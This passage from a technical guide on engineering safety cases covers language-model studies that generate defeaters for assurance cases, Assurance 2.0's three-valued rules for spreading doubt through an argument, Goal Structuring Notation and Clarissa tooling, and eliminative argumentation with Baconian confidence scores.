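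In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, most of the same researchers (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues) then tested the model on material from real systems. They took eight fragments from the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider machine protection system, which dumps the particle beam before it can cause damage, and a ninth from an air traffic control system. They removed the 20 defeaters that engineers had written for these fragments and asked the model to write its own.

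The prompt explained the notation and the three types of defeater, and told the model to go through the elements one at a time. In half of the tests, it included a simple example, in which a defective bulb defeats the claim that a light turns on. Half of the tests included background information about the system. Two assessors judged whether each of the model's defeaters could reasonably have been in the original case, and a program measured how close the defeaters were in meaning to the engineers' own.

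| Prompt | Reasonableness (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Similarity to the engineers' defeaters (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 4.72 | 0.63 |
| One example, no background | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| No example, with background | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| One example, with background | 3.89 | 0.60 |

Even the best prompt produced defeaters that the assessors found only moderately reasonable. Adding background information improved the results only when the prompt had no example, and otherwise made them worse. The automatic score, which measures similarity of wording, was nearly the same for the first two prompts. The assessors thought one of them almost worthless and the other passable, so similar wording is evidently a poor guide to whether a defeater makes sense.

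In the same year, the CoDefeater project tested language models on two systems and reported that the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Graydon and Lehman describe another comparison with human work, in which a group asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors found that the model had "completely identified more than half of all defeaters".

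Graydon and Lehman doubt how much these comparisons prove. The examples appeared in papers before the models' training ended, so a model may be repeating its training data. Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own data. The examples are also small compared with a real certification. A model also scores higher on these tests by agreeing with the engineers, although the main reason to use one is to find what the engineers missed.

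### AI-supported eliminative argumentation

A group led from the University of Toronto avoided part of this problem by asking people to judge the quality of the model's defeaters. The group had proposed the idea in *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* and tested it in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They used GPT-4 on nine fragments from two safety cases, one for the CERN system and one for an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

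The prompts used three strategies: giving background information, raising generic doubts and raising doubts specific to the system. The result was 171 defeaters. (A later paper on the same data gives the total as 171 in one place and 172 in another.)

Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used two defeaters for the cruise control to show what the group was looking for. One was that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the case's claims, which is true of every safety case and gives an engineer nothing to do. The other was that the case does not consider whether the cruise control can cope with incorrect sensor inputs. This omission would leave the test objectives incomplete and could undermine claim 3150, so an engineer can look up that claim and check the tests.

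The second defeater, unlike the first, covers what is wrong, where it applies and why it matters. Reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or did not meet the requirement, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One real defeater from the cruise control set was that the system relies on radar and machine learning whose internal workings nobody had analysed. It scored 1 for "what" because the doubt was vague, 0 for "where" because it referred to no particular claim, and 2 for "why" because unexamined workings could hide unpredictable failures.

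About 52% of the defeaters had concrete information in all three parts. Only about 5% were beyond repair, meaning completely irrelevant or incoherent. The developers of the two safety cases confirmed 25% (about 43 of the 171) as reasonable doubts or real errors.

The typical error was therefore intelligible. Even if every defeater the developers confirmed was also fully specific, another 27% of the total were specific but did not convince them. Viger likewise calls informativeness necessary but not sufficient. The 25% confirmation rate may be too low, however, because the developers were judging criticism of their own work.

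In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from the practitioners, and about 30% only from the model. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can add to a human search, but the study was small, and a defeater added to a case is not necessarily important.

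Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance cases and concluded that none had demonstrated that the approach works. To help settle the matter, they suggest comparing models with checklists. If a model is useful because it has absorbed common patterns of defeaters, engineers with a good checklist might do as well. A trial could give one group a model and another the 2025 taxonomy, with the same amount of time.

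All these results come from models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. But a better model would not solve the problems with training data and judging.

### Disagreement about what counts as good

The reviewers in the Toronto study often disagreed. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, later calculated Cohen's kappa from the reviewers' scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the adaptive cruise control, it was 0.38 for "what", 0.44 for "where" and −0.02 for "why".

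Two reviewers gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% if they had assigned their scores at random in the same proportions. For CERN, kappa was between 0.15 and 0.33. Headline figures like the 52% could therefore change a lot with different reviewers.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to solve this with a classifier that scores defeaters automatically. They trained it mostly on defeaters where the two reviewers agreed and tested it on 92 others, most of which the reviewers disagreed on. They report an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84. They also report that the classifier agreed more closely with each reviewer than the reviewers did with each other.

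Both results are weaker than they look. When compared with one reviewer at a time, the same classifier had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.69. The reviewers' agreement with each other was bound to be low because the test consisted mainly of cases on which they had disagreed. The classifier also gave the top score in 92% of judgements on "what" and "why" (169 of 184), whereas the two reviewers gave it in 55% and 68%. If engineers used it as a filter, it would pass nearly everything and still leave them with a long list of poor defeaters.

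### Missed defeaters and floods of trivial ones

A search can fail by missing serious defeaters or by producing so many trivial ones that nobody notices the serious ones. Both failures leave signs in the register, the running list of defeaters and how each one was handled.

A missed defeater doesn't appear in the register, so a reviewer has to look for signs that the search was incomplete. One branch of the argument may have 30 entries and another none, or the same two engineers may have raised every defeater in the same week. The hazard analysis may contain findings that nobody added to the register. Later, it is a bad sign if new defeaters come mainly from failed tests and incidents, because the search should have found some of them first.

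A register with mostly rebutting defeaters and few that challenge an inference suggests that people examined the system more closely than the reasoning. In the CERN and air traffic control fragments that Shahandashti and colleagues used, 16 of the engineers' 20 defeaters were rebutting ones, and most of these described a component that might fail or a signal that might not arrive. Only two challenged an inference. The researchers picked the CERN fragments at random, so the full case may be more balanced.

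When a search produces too many defeaters, the entries tend to repeat "unless the sensor fails", "unless the transmitter fails" and so on through the parts list, and someone closes 40 of them in an afternoon with the same sentence. Hardly any of them lead to a change in the system, the argument or the tests. A long register can also miss important defeaters. For example, it might have 300 entries about failing components and none about whether the tests used the right version of the software.

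Viger argues that defeaters invented by a model are a limited danger because they create false doubt rather than false confidence, which leads to too much caution rather than an unsafe system. This is true of a single defeater but less convincing for a long list. If 43 of 171 defeaters are worth having and each takes ten minutes to review, the engineers spend about 21 of their 28 hours on the other 128. They may start to rush and dismiss a real problem. Bloomfield lists this "swamping" among the drawbacks he saw, along with distraction and reduced scrutiny.

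Some simple rules reduce the number of defeaters to investigate. A defeater should state what might be wrong, where and why before it enters the register. Entries with the same cause can share one investigation. The team can also ask what it would do differently if a defeater were true. Someone could use these rules to get rid of an awkward doubt, so the team should keep the original list and have a second person check the removals.

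### Fluent challenges and human understanding

Bloomfield distinguishes between producing a safety case efficiently and coming to understand the system and its risks through the work. UK nuclear regulation expects a safety case to demonstrate that understanding. Automation can improve efficiency while damaging understanding. An engineer who struggles for a day to think of ways the cruise control could fail learns how it works, even if the list is short. The engineer may learn very little from reading a longer, better-written list that a model produced in a minute.

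Bloomfield tested ChatGPT and Gemini by giving them a report from HARDENS, a project on digital safety systems for nuclear reactors, and asking them for defeaters. Both lists covered similar core risks, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. They also differed in useful ways. For example, Gemini's list included weaknesses in the assurance case itself, while ChatGPT's included poor version control. Neither model produced the defeater Bloomfield considered key, although they found the general class it belonged to.

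He found that talking with the models helped his understanding and gave him something like a second opinion. He also found it "somewhat addictive" and saw that it could replace actual thought. The models' text is persuasive, so it is tempting to accept a challenge, or a proposed answer to it, without checking. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model differs from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. In their view, the thinking is the hard part, so automating the typing may not save much.

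Researchers first used models to find defeaters and later to review whole assurance cases. For these reviews too, *LLMs as Judges* concluded that human reviewers still had to refine the models' output.

Human reviewers often know things that are not in the documents. If a model generates the doubt that dirt could block the cruise control's radar, a mechanic may know that this happens every winter and that drivers ignore the warning light. Experienced reviewers can also judge which of 50 valid doubts could change the decision. Bloomfield regards this judgement as the most important.

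For these reasons, people should write their own lists first and use a model afterwards, as the practitioners in the Toronto group's study preferred. The model may then fill gaps after the engineers have thought for themselves. For each machine-written defeater the team keeps, one engineer should explain to a colleague, without reading from the text, how it could lead to harm and what evidence would show whether it is true. If nobody can do that for the defeater about the cruise control's sensor inputs, the team is not ready to close it, however well it is written.

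## How to trace a doubt through the argument and resolve it

Once the team has listed the defeaters, it needs to know how much of the safety case each one calls into question. A doubt about one wind test might affect a single claim or the whole argument, and in a 500-page case nobody can tell which just by reading it. Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for working this out in their 2024 report on Assurance 2.0.

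### Three values

Under these rules every claim has one of three values, and so does the claim that a defeater makes:

- A claim is true when the argument beneath it is complete and no open defeater challenges it.
- It is false when something in the case shows that it is wrong.
- It is unsupported in every other situation, for example when nobody has argued for it yet, or when someone has challenged it and nobody has answered.

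The values describe the state of the argument, so an unsupported claim may still be correct. They start with the evidence and assumptions at the bottom and pass upwards one step at a time.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption, marked and justified as one | True |
| Claim with no argument beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim that rests on a separate case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet |
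| Claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence is strongly in favour, false if it is strongly against, otherwise unsupported |
| Conclusion of an ordinary argument step | True if every subclaim and side claim is true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim challenged by an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
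| Claim challenged by an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |

Most defeaters are ordinary, which Bloomfield and colleagues also call exploratory. They give some reason for doubt and can point at any part of the case. A defeater that points at an argument step or an item of evidence affects the claim directly above that step or item.

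An exact defeater makes a stronger statement by asserting the precise negation of the claim it points to. If that claim has its own argument, the team must set the argument aside.

A challenge overrides any support the claim already has. A doubt that nobody has investigated is an unsupported claim, so it blocks the argument just as a proven one does. The engineer's note about the missing turbulence tests would therefore leave the drone's top claim unsupported as soon as the note was added to the case.

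Under the rules, every argument step counts as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Every claim in a case that nobody has examined can therefore come out true, just as in a case that has survived two years of hostile review.

Values also pass only upwards. If someone doubts the definition of "safe" near the top of a case, the evidence further down may be about the wrong thing, but the claims there stay true. Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss passing doubt downwards, but conclude that any rule for it would be contested, because nobody can calculate which parts of an argument need to change.

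### Why a true defeater leaves a claim unsupported

Suppose the team confirms that the manufacturer's tests left out turbulence. The defeater is true, but the drone may still be able to fly in winds of up to 10 m/s, so "unsupported" is the right value for that claim.

The same caution applies when a subclaim really is false. In the drone case, the flight is safe if all five conditions are within limits. If the temperature is 41 °C, one degree over the limit, the flight may still be safe, because the manufacturer may have left a margin. Concluding that it is unsafe would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "not A" to "not B". When A is false, "if A, then B" holds whether or not B is true, so it gives no information about B. A false subclaim in an ordinary argument step therefore makes the parent claim "unsupported", never "false".

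An unsupported top claim is still enough reason to withhold approval. The team's next step depends on the value of the defeater that caused it. If the defeater is unsupported, someone needs to finish investigating it. If it is true, the argument has to change, and the drone may have to change too.

Exact defeaters can pass on "false", but they are easy to misuse. For example, an engineer claims that a light bulb has a long life, and a colleague objects that it does not. The engineer answers the objection with the defeater "It is not the case that the bulb does not have a long life". In classical logic, this only restates the original claim. The reply has to add something new, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise aiming it at a particular claim in the argument for the objection, such as the claim that bulbs of this type burn out quickly.

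### The electric light, claim by claim

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light and wants to show that it is OK, which is the top claim. The three subclaims are that the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. A side claim is that these are the only things to consider. All four are true, so the top claim is true.

Then someone attaches an ordinary defeater to the side claim, objecting that checking the three parts is not enough because the light could work today and fail next week. This doubt is right if the bulb wears out, the switch soon fails or the wiring soon fails. Any one of these is enough, so the step joins them with "or" instead of "and".

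The team develops only the branch about the bulb. This branch claims that the bulb is OK now but wears out, and the team challenges that claim with an exact defeater stating that the bulb has a long life. This is a second-level defeater, meaning that it challenges part of the case for another defeater. Showing either that the bulb is an LED or that its label promises 10,000 hours would support it. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED.

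| Claim | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | True | The evidence is present |
| The bulb has a long life | True | An LED is enough |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out | False | The exact defeater against it is true |
| The switch is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | Nobody has argued for it |
| The wiring is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | Nobody has argued for it |
| Checking the three parts is not enough | Unsupported | None of the three ways to fail is true |
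| The three parts are the only things to consider | Unsupported | An unresolved defeater challenges it |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | Its side claim is unsupported |

The favorable finding about the bulb removes one worry, but nobody has shown whether the switch or the wiring will fail. The doubt therefore stays open, and the top claim remains unsupported.

Read strictly, the rules do not let the team close the doubt by showing that the switch and the wiring will last too. All three ways to fail would then be false, but a step joined with "or" gives only "true" or "unsupported", so the doubt would remain unsupported. There might be a fourth way to fail, such as a blown fuse. To close the doubt, the team would have to attach an exact defeater to the doubt itself and argue that all three parts will last and that there is no other way to fail. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend an exact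 defeater whenever the subclaims are equivalent to the conclusion and the team wants "false" to travel upwards.

In the example, the investigation showed that the original claim was too vague. Bloomfield and colleagues would rewrite it to state that the light works now and will probably keep working for a specified time and pattern of use. The argument then splits into a "now" branch and a "future" branch. The work on the bulb moves into the future branch, where the three parts are joined with "and" because the light needs all of them to last.

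They admit nobody would normally take such a long route. An engineer who realised the light might soon fail would enter that as an assumption, which makes the doubt true, and revise the argument straight away.

Choosing between "and" and "or" can be difficult in larger systems. Suppose a machine has two redundant controllers, A and B, and needs only one of them. Claiming "controller A works or controller B works" would let a team argue for A alone and ignore B, even though nobody knows in advance which one will be working. Bloomfield and colleagues would require the team to show that the machine is safe in three situations: with only A working, with only B working, and with both working. The last matters because the controllers could interfere with each other.

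### Five ways to respond

If the doubt looks like a false alarm, the team tries to refute it, which means giving it the value "false". Inside a case, a doubt becomes false only if the evidence is strongly against it, an exact defeater of it is true, or the team accepts it as a residual risk. An ordinary objection makes the doubt unsupported, and an unsupported doubt still blocks the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues write more loosely that a sound second-level defeater refutes the defeater above it, but under their own rules this is true only of an exact defeater.

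When the doubt turns out to be true, the team can repair the system. The electrician might replace a switch known to fail after a few months. The team can also add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition in operation and prevents harm, for example by landing a drone when gusts approach its limit. Either way, someone then marks the defeater as "addressed", and it stays in the case as a comment. Such comments can confuse later readers, because they describe a flaw that is no longer there. The team can instead rewrite the investigation so that it refutes the doubt for the repaired system.

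Narrowing the claim takes less work. If the electrician claims only that the light works today, next month's failures are outside the claim and the doubt no longer applies. But the light is as likely to fail as before, so this helps only if the people who use the light know the claim no longer covers next month.

When a doubt is about evidence, the natural response is to gather more. If nobody knows how long this type of switch lasts, the electrician can test a few switches.

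The last option is to designate the doubt as a residual risk. A later section covers when that is justified. A designated doubt counts as false. If the electrician designates the doubt about future failure, the side claim and the top claim both count as true again, as if someone had refuted the doubt, even though nobody has touched the light or learned anything new about it.

Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add that the developers must show that the risk is below a threshold for concern. But the justification is not used in the calculation, so "should be fine" has the same effect on the top claim as "The manufacturer tested 500 of these switches". The result depends on a human judgement that no tool checks, much as the Nimrod safety case depended on the rating of hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

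Someone also has to set assumptions and "addressed" marks by hand. A reviewer with one afternoon for a large case could reasonably list all three and read the reasons given for each.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a refuted defeater "retired". A case is open while it has an active defeater or an unfinished part, and otherwise closed. Closing a case doesn't show that the steps in its argument are good, so readers still have to judge them.

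Rushby wants answered objections to stay in the case, but engineers disagree about whether reviewers should see them. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate".

### How evidence makes a claim true or false

Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about what the evidence is from a claim about what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes to decide where to add armour. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no holes, because the count covered only planes that had survived and so showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The count was correct, so the defeater belongs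 at the step from the count to the conclusion that the fuselage needed armour.

To judge that step, engineers use confirmation measures, such as the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure from the drone example. Another, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

where *C* is the claim, *¬C* its negation and *E* the evidence. It is positive when the evidence favours the claim, zero when the evidence is irrelevant and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. The Kemeny and Oppenheim measure uses the same two probabilities but keeps the result between −1 and 1.

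Take the claim that a type of bulb lasts 10,000 hours, with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10:

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of the bulbs all ran for 10,000 hours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| The packet promises 10,000 hours | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Half the sample failed within 2,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.5 | −1.70 |

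The successful test supports the claim, and the failed one would make it false. The label adds almost no support, because in this example makers of poor bulbs print it nearly as often as makers of good ones. In the electric-light argument, however, the label would have been enough to show that the bulb has a long life, so a reviewer might well attach a defeater there.

Neither paper fixes how large the measure must be before a claim counts as true, so a person has to decide. The choice of measure also affects how strong the evidence looks. An engineer who thought the claim 50% likely before the successful test should think it 90% likely afterwards. For a change of this size, Bloomfield and Rushby use John Maynard Keynes's measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. They get 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But a probability of 50% can at most double, so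 Keynes's measure could not have exceeded 0.30 here. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change.

Probabilities can also help a team choose what evidence to collect next. If *E*₁ is the evidence the team already has and *E*₂ is the new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1 \wedge E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C \wedge E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence in the claim. The right side is large when the new evidence would be unlikely given only the old evidence, but likely if the claim is also true. After one successful test, bulbs from the same batch would probably pass a second test even if the claim were false. Examining the bulb's circuit for parts that overheat would probably teach the team more.

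### How Goal Structuring Notation handles a challenge

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that the University of York developed. GSN calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional body, maintains the standard. Version 3, from 2021, has a "dialectic" extension for recording objections. The club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases when it introduces the extension.

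A dashed arrow with an open head marks a challenge to any element of the argument, to the link between two elements, or to another challenge. For the electric light, the arrow would run from "the light may soon fail" to the step it challenges. If the challenge succeeds, the engineer draws a large X over whatever it has defeated.

GSN has no rule for how defeat spreads through an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the standard leaves this as "a matter for expert judgement" and treats reorganising the argument as the more likely response. They also point out that GSN has no equivalent of "unsupported", so an element either stands or is defeated. In one open-source GSN tool, users type `defeated: true` next to each defeated element (the manual covers the extension under *Dialectic Extension*).

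An expert using GSN can see at once that a trivial doubt about the switch doesn't matter. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the same doubt blocks the top claim as completely as a proven fire hazard, and someone has to deal with it before the case can close. But when experts make the judgment, an X near the bottom of a large diagram may never affect the top, because nobody thought about the consequences or because somebody did and didn't say so. With fixed rules, the team has to answer the doubt or record that they have accepted it.

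Bloomfield and colleagues believe their approach best balances usefulness and rigour, but they report no trial in which engineers used both methods on the same case. The fixed rules seem better for a case with hundreds of defeaters and several authors. The difference is probably small for a two-page argument.

### Clarissa/ASCE and the translation into logic

ASCE is a program for drawing and editing assurance cases, sold by the British company Adelard. It also supports GSN, and Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* describes it as the most widely used commercial tool for that notation. Clarissa is a research project by Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It added Assurance 2.0 tools to ASCE, where defeaters appear as red ovals and claims as blue ones.

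One of these tools translates a case into a logic program, a list of rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. Part of the electric-light argument would look roughly like this:

```
light_ok :- bulb_ok, switch_ok, wiring_ok, list_complete.
list_complete :- reasons_for_list, -may_soon_fail.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". The minus sign stands for strict negation, so the second rule applies only if the program can prove that the light will not soon fail. If it can prove neither that the light will soon fail nor that it won't, `list_complete` and `light_ok` both stay unproved, which is how the program represents "unsupported".

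The language, answer set programming, also has a weaker negation that requires only the absence of a proof. With that version, the program would accept the side claim because nobody had proved the doubt. Unproven doubts would then disappear from the result, but a safety case needs to show them until they are resolved.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) applies the translation to a safety and security case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone system. For each claim, the user enters an object (such as the ArduCopter software), a property ("fit for purpose") and an environment (the software's intended environment). The program then tries to prove the top claim. If it fails, the user can ask it to prove the claim's negation, and the answer lists the unresolved defeaters.

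The program can also find some problems that nobody has recorded. Users can write a rule that the same object must not have both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks", and the program reports any object that has both. Another rule for ArduCopter required every assessment to be complete, and the program found that the case had no statement that the security assessment was complete. These checks depend on the quality of the rules and the vocabulary. If one engineer enters "safe" and another "acceptably safe", the program treats them as unrelated unless someone has written a rule connecting them. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but no count of errors found or hours saved.

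According to the 2024 report, the software did not yet support reasoning with false claims. It probably does now, because in the August 2025 revision of their paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a plugin that applies the three-valued method to cases with defeaters. But they do not mention the earlier gap, and the passage may be older than the revision. A user can check by entering the electric-light argument and seeing whether the software marks "the bulb is OK now but wears out" as false.

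The software still had other limits in August 2025. It did not interpret claims written in ordinary English, so it could not tell whether one claim negated another, and users had to mark exact defeaters themselves. It also could not judge whether an argument step was sound. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which language models turn claims into objects, properties and environments, and they plan to develop the idea. Murugesan and colleagues described ASCE's support for this as limited.

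Clarissa can calculate a probability for the top claim by adding up the doubts beneath it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommended this method in February 2025 as a reasonable choice for rough estimates. But the method can give a worse case a better score. Suppose the claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring each carry 2% doubt, and ignore the side claim. The doubt about the light is then 6%, but it falls to 4% if the electrician deletes the argument about the wiring. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, acknowledged this problem in the original paper but expected human judgement to correct for it. In the August 2025 revision, they no longer recommend the method for general use and refer to a more precise replacement that was still in preparation.

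## Arguing for safety only by eliminating doubts

To show that a light works, an electrician using Assurance 2.0 would make a positive argument and test it with defeaters. With eliminative argumentation, the electrician would instead list the reasons why the light might not work and rule them out one by one. The claim that the light works would have no other support.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, beginning with *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They took the idea from Francis Bacon's eliminative induction. In 1620 Bacon criticised people for accepting a general rule because they had collected many examples of it, when a single counterexample would refute it. He thought support for a rule should grow with the variety of circumstances in which it holds.

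The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this into a formal theory. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) retells his example of Karl von Frisch's experiments with bees. To test whether bees recognise colours, von Frisch checked whether they would return to sugar on a blue card. Bees that return may be following the smell or the shape, and repeating the trial a thousand times would not rule that out, so von Frisch varied the smell and the shape too. The hundred drone flights in still air had the same weakness as repeating the bee trial unchanged.

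### How the argument works

*Eliminative Induction* (2013), by the same three engineers, applies the method to the claim that nobody can misread the markings on the keys of a medical device's keypad.

| Element | In the keypad case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The keypad markings are unambiguous |
| Rebutting defeater, starting with "Unless" | Unless users made errors because they misread the markings |
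| Evidence | Logs of user trials, showing no errors |
| Undermining defeater, starting with "But" | But the logs are inaccurate |
| Inference rule | If users made no errors, the markings are unambiguous |
| Undercutting defeater, starting with "Unless" | Unless the users were atypical |

Before looking for evidence, the team asks what would make someone doubt the claim. In this case, experts might find an ambiguous marking, or users might make mistakes in trials. An expert review that finds no ambiguous markings removes the first doubt only if the experts looked at the current design and did the review properly. Trial logs that show no mistakes remove the second only if they are accurate, the trials were numerous enough, and the users and conditions were typical. Each condition raises a new doubt, which the team adds to the argument below the previous one, until nobody has another doubt worth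 raising.

Evidence counts only if it removes a doubt. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a particular doubt, another 15,000 add nothing.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* describes two marks that can end a branch. "Assumed OK" means the team considers a defeater obviously false. "Is OK" goes on an inference rule that merely restates its premise, so nothing can undercut it. For example, if an error would show up whenever its piece of code runs, and every piece has run without trouble, then no piece contains such an error.

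*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses slightly different marks: "OK" for accepted evidence, "UNA" for evidence that is not yet available and "Res" for residual doubt. Its example argues that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. A storm over the Pacific should bring enough moisture, unless the wind changes or the storm misses the city. The paper gives evidence against both possibilities, but a doubt remains about each item, and it marks those two doubts "Res".

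A reviewer should probably read these end marks first. Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification for every doubt a team accepts, but here "Res" or "Assumed OK" can end a branch without further argument.

### Baconian confidence

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting eliminated doubts. If a team has identified *n* doubts about a claim and eliminated *i* of them, its Baconian confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". They count only the doubts at or nearest the bottom of the argument, because these replace the more general ones above. The keypad team has eliminated four of its six doubts but has not shown that the users and conditions were typical, so its score is 4|6. Under the three-valued rules of Assurance 2.0, the two open doubts would leave the claim unsupported.

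A score of 2|4 can't be reduced to 1|2 as a fraction could, because 2|4 means that two doubts are unanswered and 1|2 means that one is.

Baconian confidence also differs from the probability that the claim is true. Goodenough and colleagues imagine a program with four blocks of code, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a glaring error. Before any testing, the chance that the whole program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999, while Baconian confidence goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the Baconian change more informative because it reflects what the test achieved. But someone deciding whether to use the program would also want to know that it was very probably free of glaring errors before the test. Goodenough and colleagues address this by putting the probability into the claim ("the system is safe with 99.99% probability")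 and looking for doubts about that claim.

The score can fall when a team learns something. Suppose the drone pilot claims that the battery will last for the flight and lists three doubts:

- The battery may have aged. A capacity test eliminates this doubt.
- Gusts may drain it too quickly. Trial flights eliminate this one.
- The charge indicator may read too high. Nobody has checked.

The score is 2|3. Then a colleague points out that the planned 16 minutes may not include the flight back to the pilot. This fourth doubt worsens the score to 2|4, even though the team has lost no evidence and knows more than before.

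The team is reasonably less sure, since it has found a way for the drone to run out of power. But it would be a mistake to treat the earlier 2|3 as a measure of how good the claim was. A second team that never thinks about the flight back keeps its 2|3 and looks better, so rewarding high scores rewards people for not looking for doubts, much as a regulator does by counting admitted faults. If the pilot checks the plan and finds that it includes the flight back, the score rises to 3|4.

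### Objections to the count

A team that thinks of one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1, which by definition is total confidence. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of doubts is ever complete, just as no hazard analysis is. They argue that people always have to stop looking at some point, and that their method makes the decision to stop visible to reviewers. They also include the worry in the argument itself, as in the keypad case, which has an undercutting defeater for the possibility that the team has overlooked a relevant design error.

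This defends the method well but not the number, because that one defeater stands for everything the team has missed and yet counts for no more than the doubt about the logs. Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, acknowledge that listing doubts only changes the question from "Do the subclaims support the claim?" to "Have we found all the doubts?". Like Rushby, they want a further argument about the search for doubts, and even then they expect some doubt to remain.

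Doubts also differ in weight. Graydon gives two defeaters for a set of software test results: the engineers tested the wrong version, or random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. A team that eliminates either one scores 1|2, but a team that has ruled out only the memory errors has learned almost nothing.

Cohen avoided this problem by putting his tests in order. Each test repeated the conditions of the earlier ones and added a new one, so passing test 4 always meant more than passing test 3. His scores were ranks, which show order but not the size of the differences. Goodenough and colleagues kept his notation without the ordering, and Graydon points out that a weaker argument may then get a higher score.

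In 2012 they acknowledged that some defeaters are more likely than others and promised to study the matter. By 2013, according to Graydon, they had decided that weights were "not essential" because developers would not pad a case with low-impact defeaters. This reply is weak because it assumes developers will behave well, and because removing the trivial doubts does not make the remaining ones equal in weight.

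Goodenough and colleagues have a better reply to deliberate padding. They advise readers to ignore the proportion and look at how many doubts are still open. If the pilot added seven silly doubts, such as "Unless the battery is missing", and eliminated them all, 2|4 would become 9|11, but two doubts would still be open. Graydon describes a later proposal by Duan and colleagues that departs from this advice. It converts the counts into probability distributions, in which 8 out of 10 gives more confidence than 4 out of 5, although it leaves twice as many doubts open.

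But even honest engineers can count different numbers of open doubts, depending on how they divide them up. Suppose a program has ten yes-or-no branches in a row. One test that takes every "yes" and another that takes every "no" will together run every block of code, so an engineer who counts blocks has no open doubts once both tests pass. The same program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths, so an engineer who counts paths, and accepts only a successful run of each path as an answer, still has 1,022 open doubts. Goodenough and colleagues give a smaller example, in which one test scores 3|4 by blocks and 1|2 by paths, and they warn against comparing scores from different arguments.

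Given that warning, the number is useful for little more than showing a team how far it has got through its own list of doubts. Graydon knew of no study showing that the benefits of the count outweigh the risk of misleading people, and he recommended renaming it to avoid confusion with Cohen's ranks. The list of open doubts is much more useful because a reviewer can see which ones matter.

The 2023 paper by Diemert and colleagues moves in this direction with a pattern for combining evidence that uses the levels "unknown", "low", "moderate" and "high". In one example, inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defects, and a formal proof would raise this to high. Engineers have to judge and justify each level, which is less tidy than counting, but they can give a proof more weight than another test.

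### From "not unsafe" to "safe"

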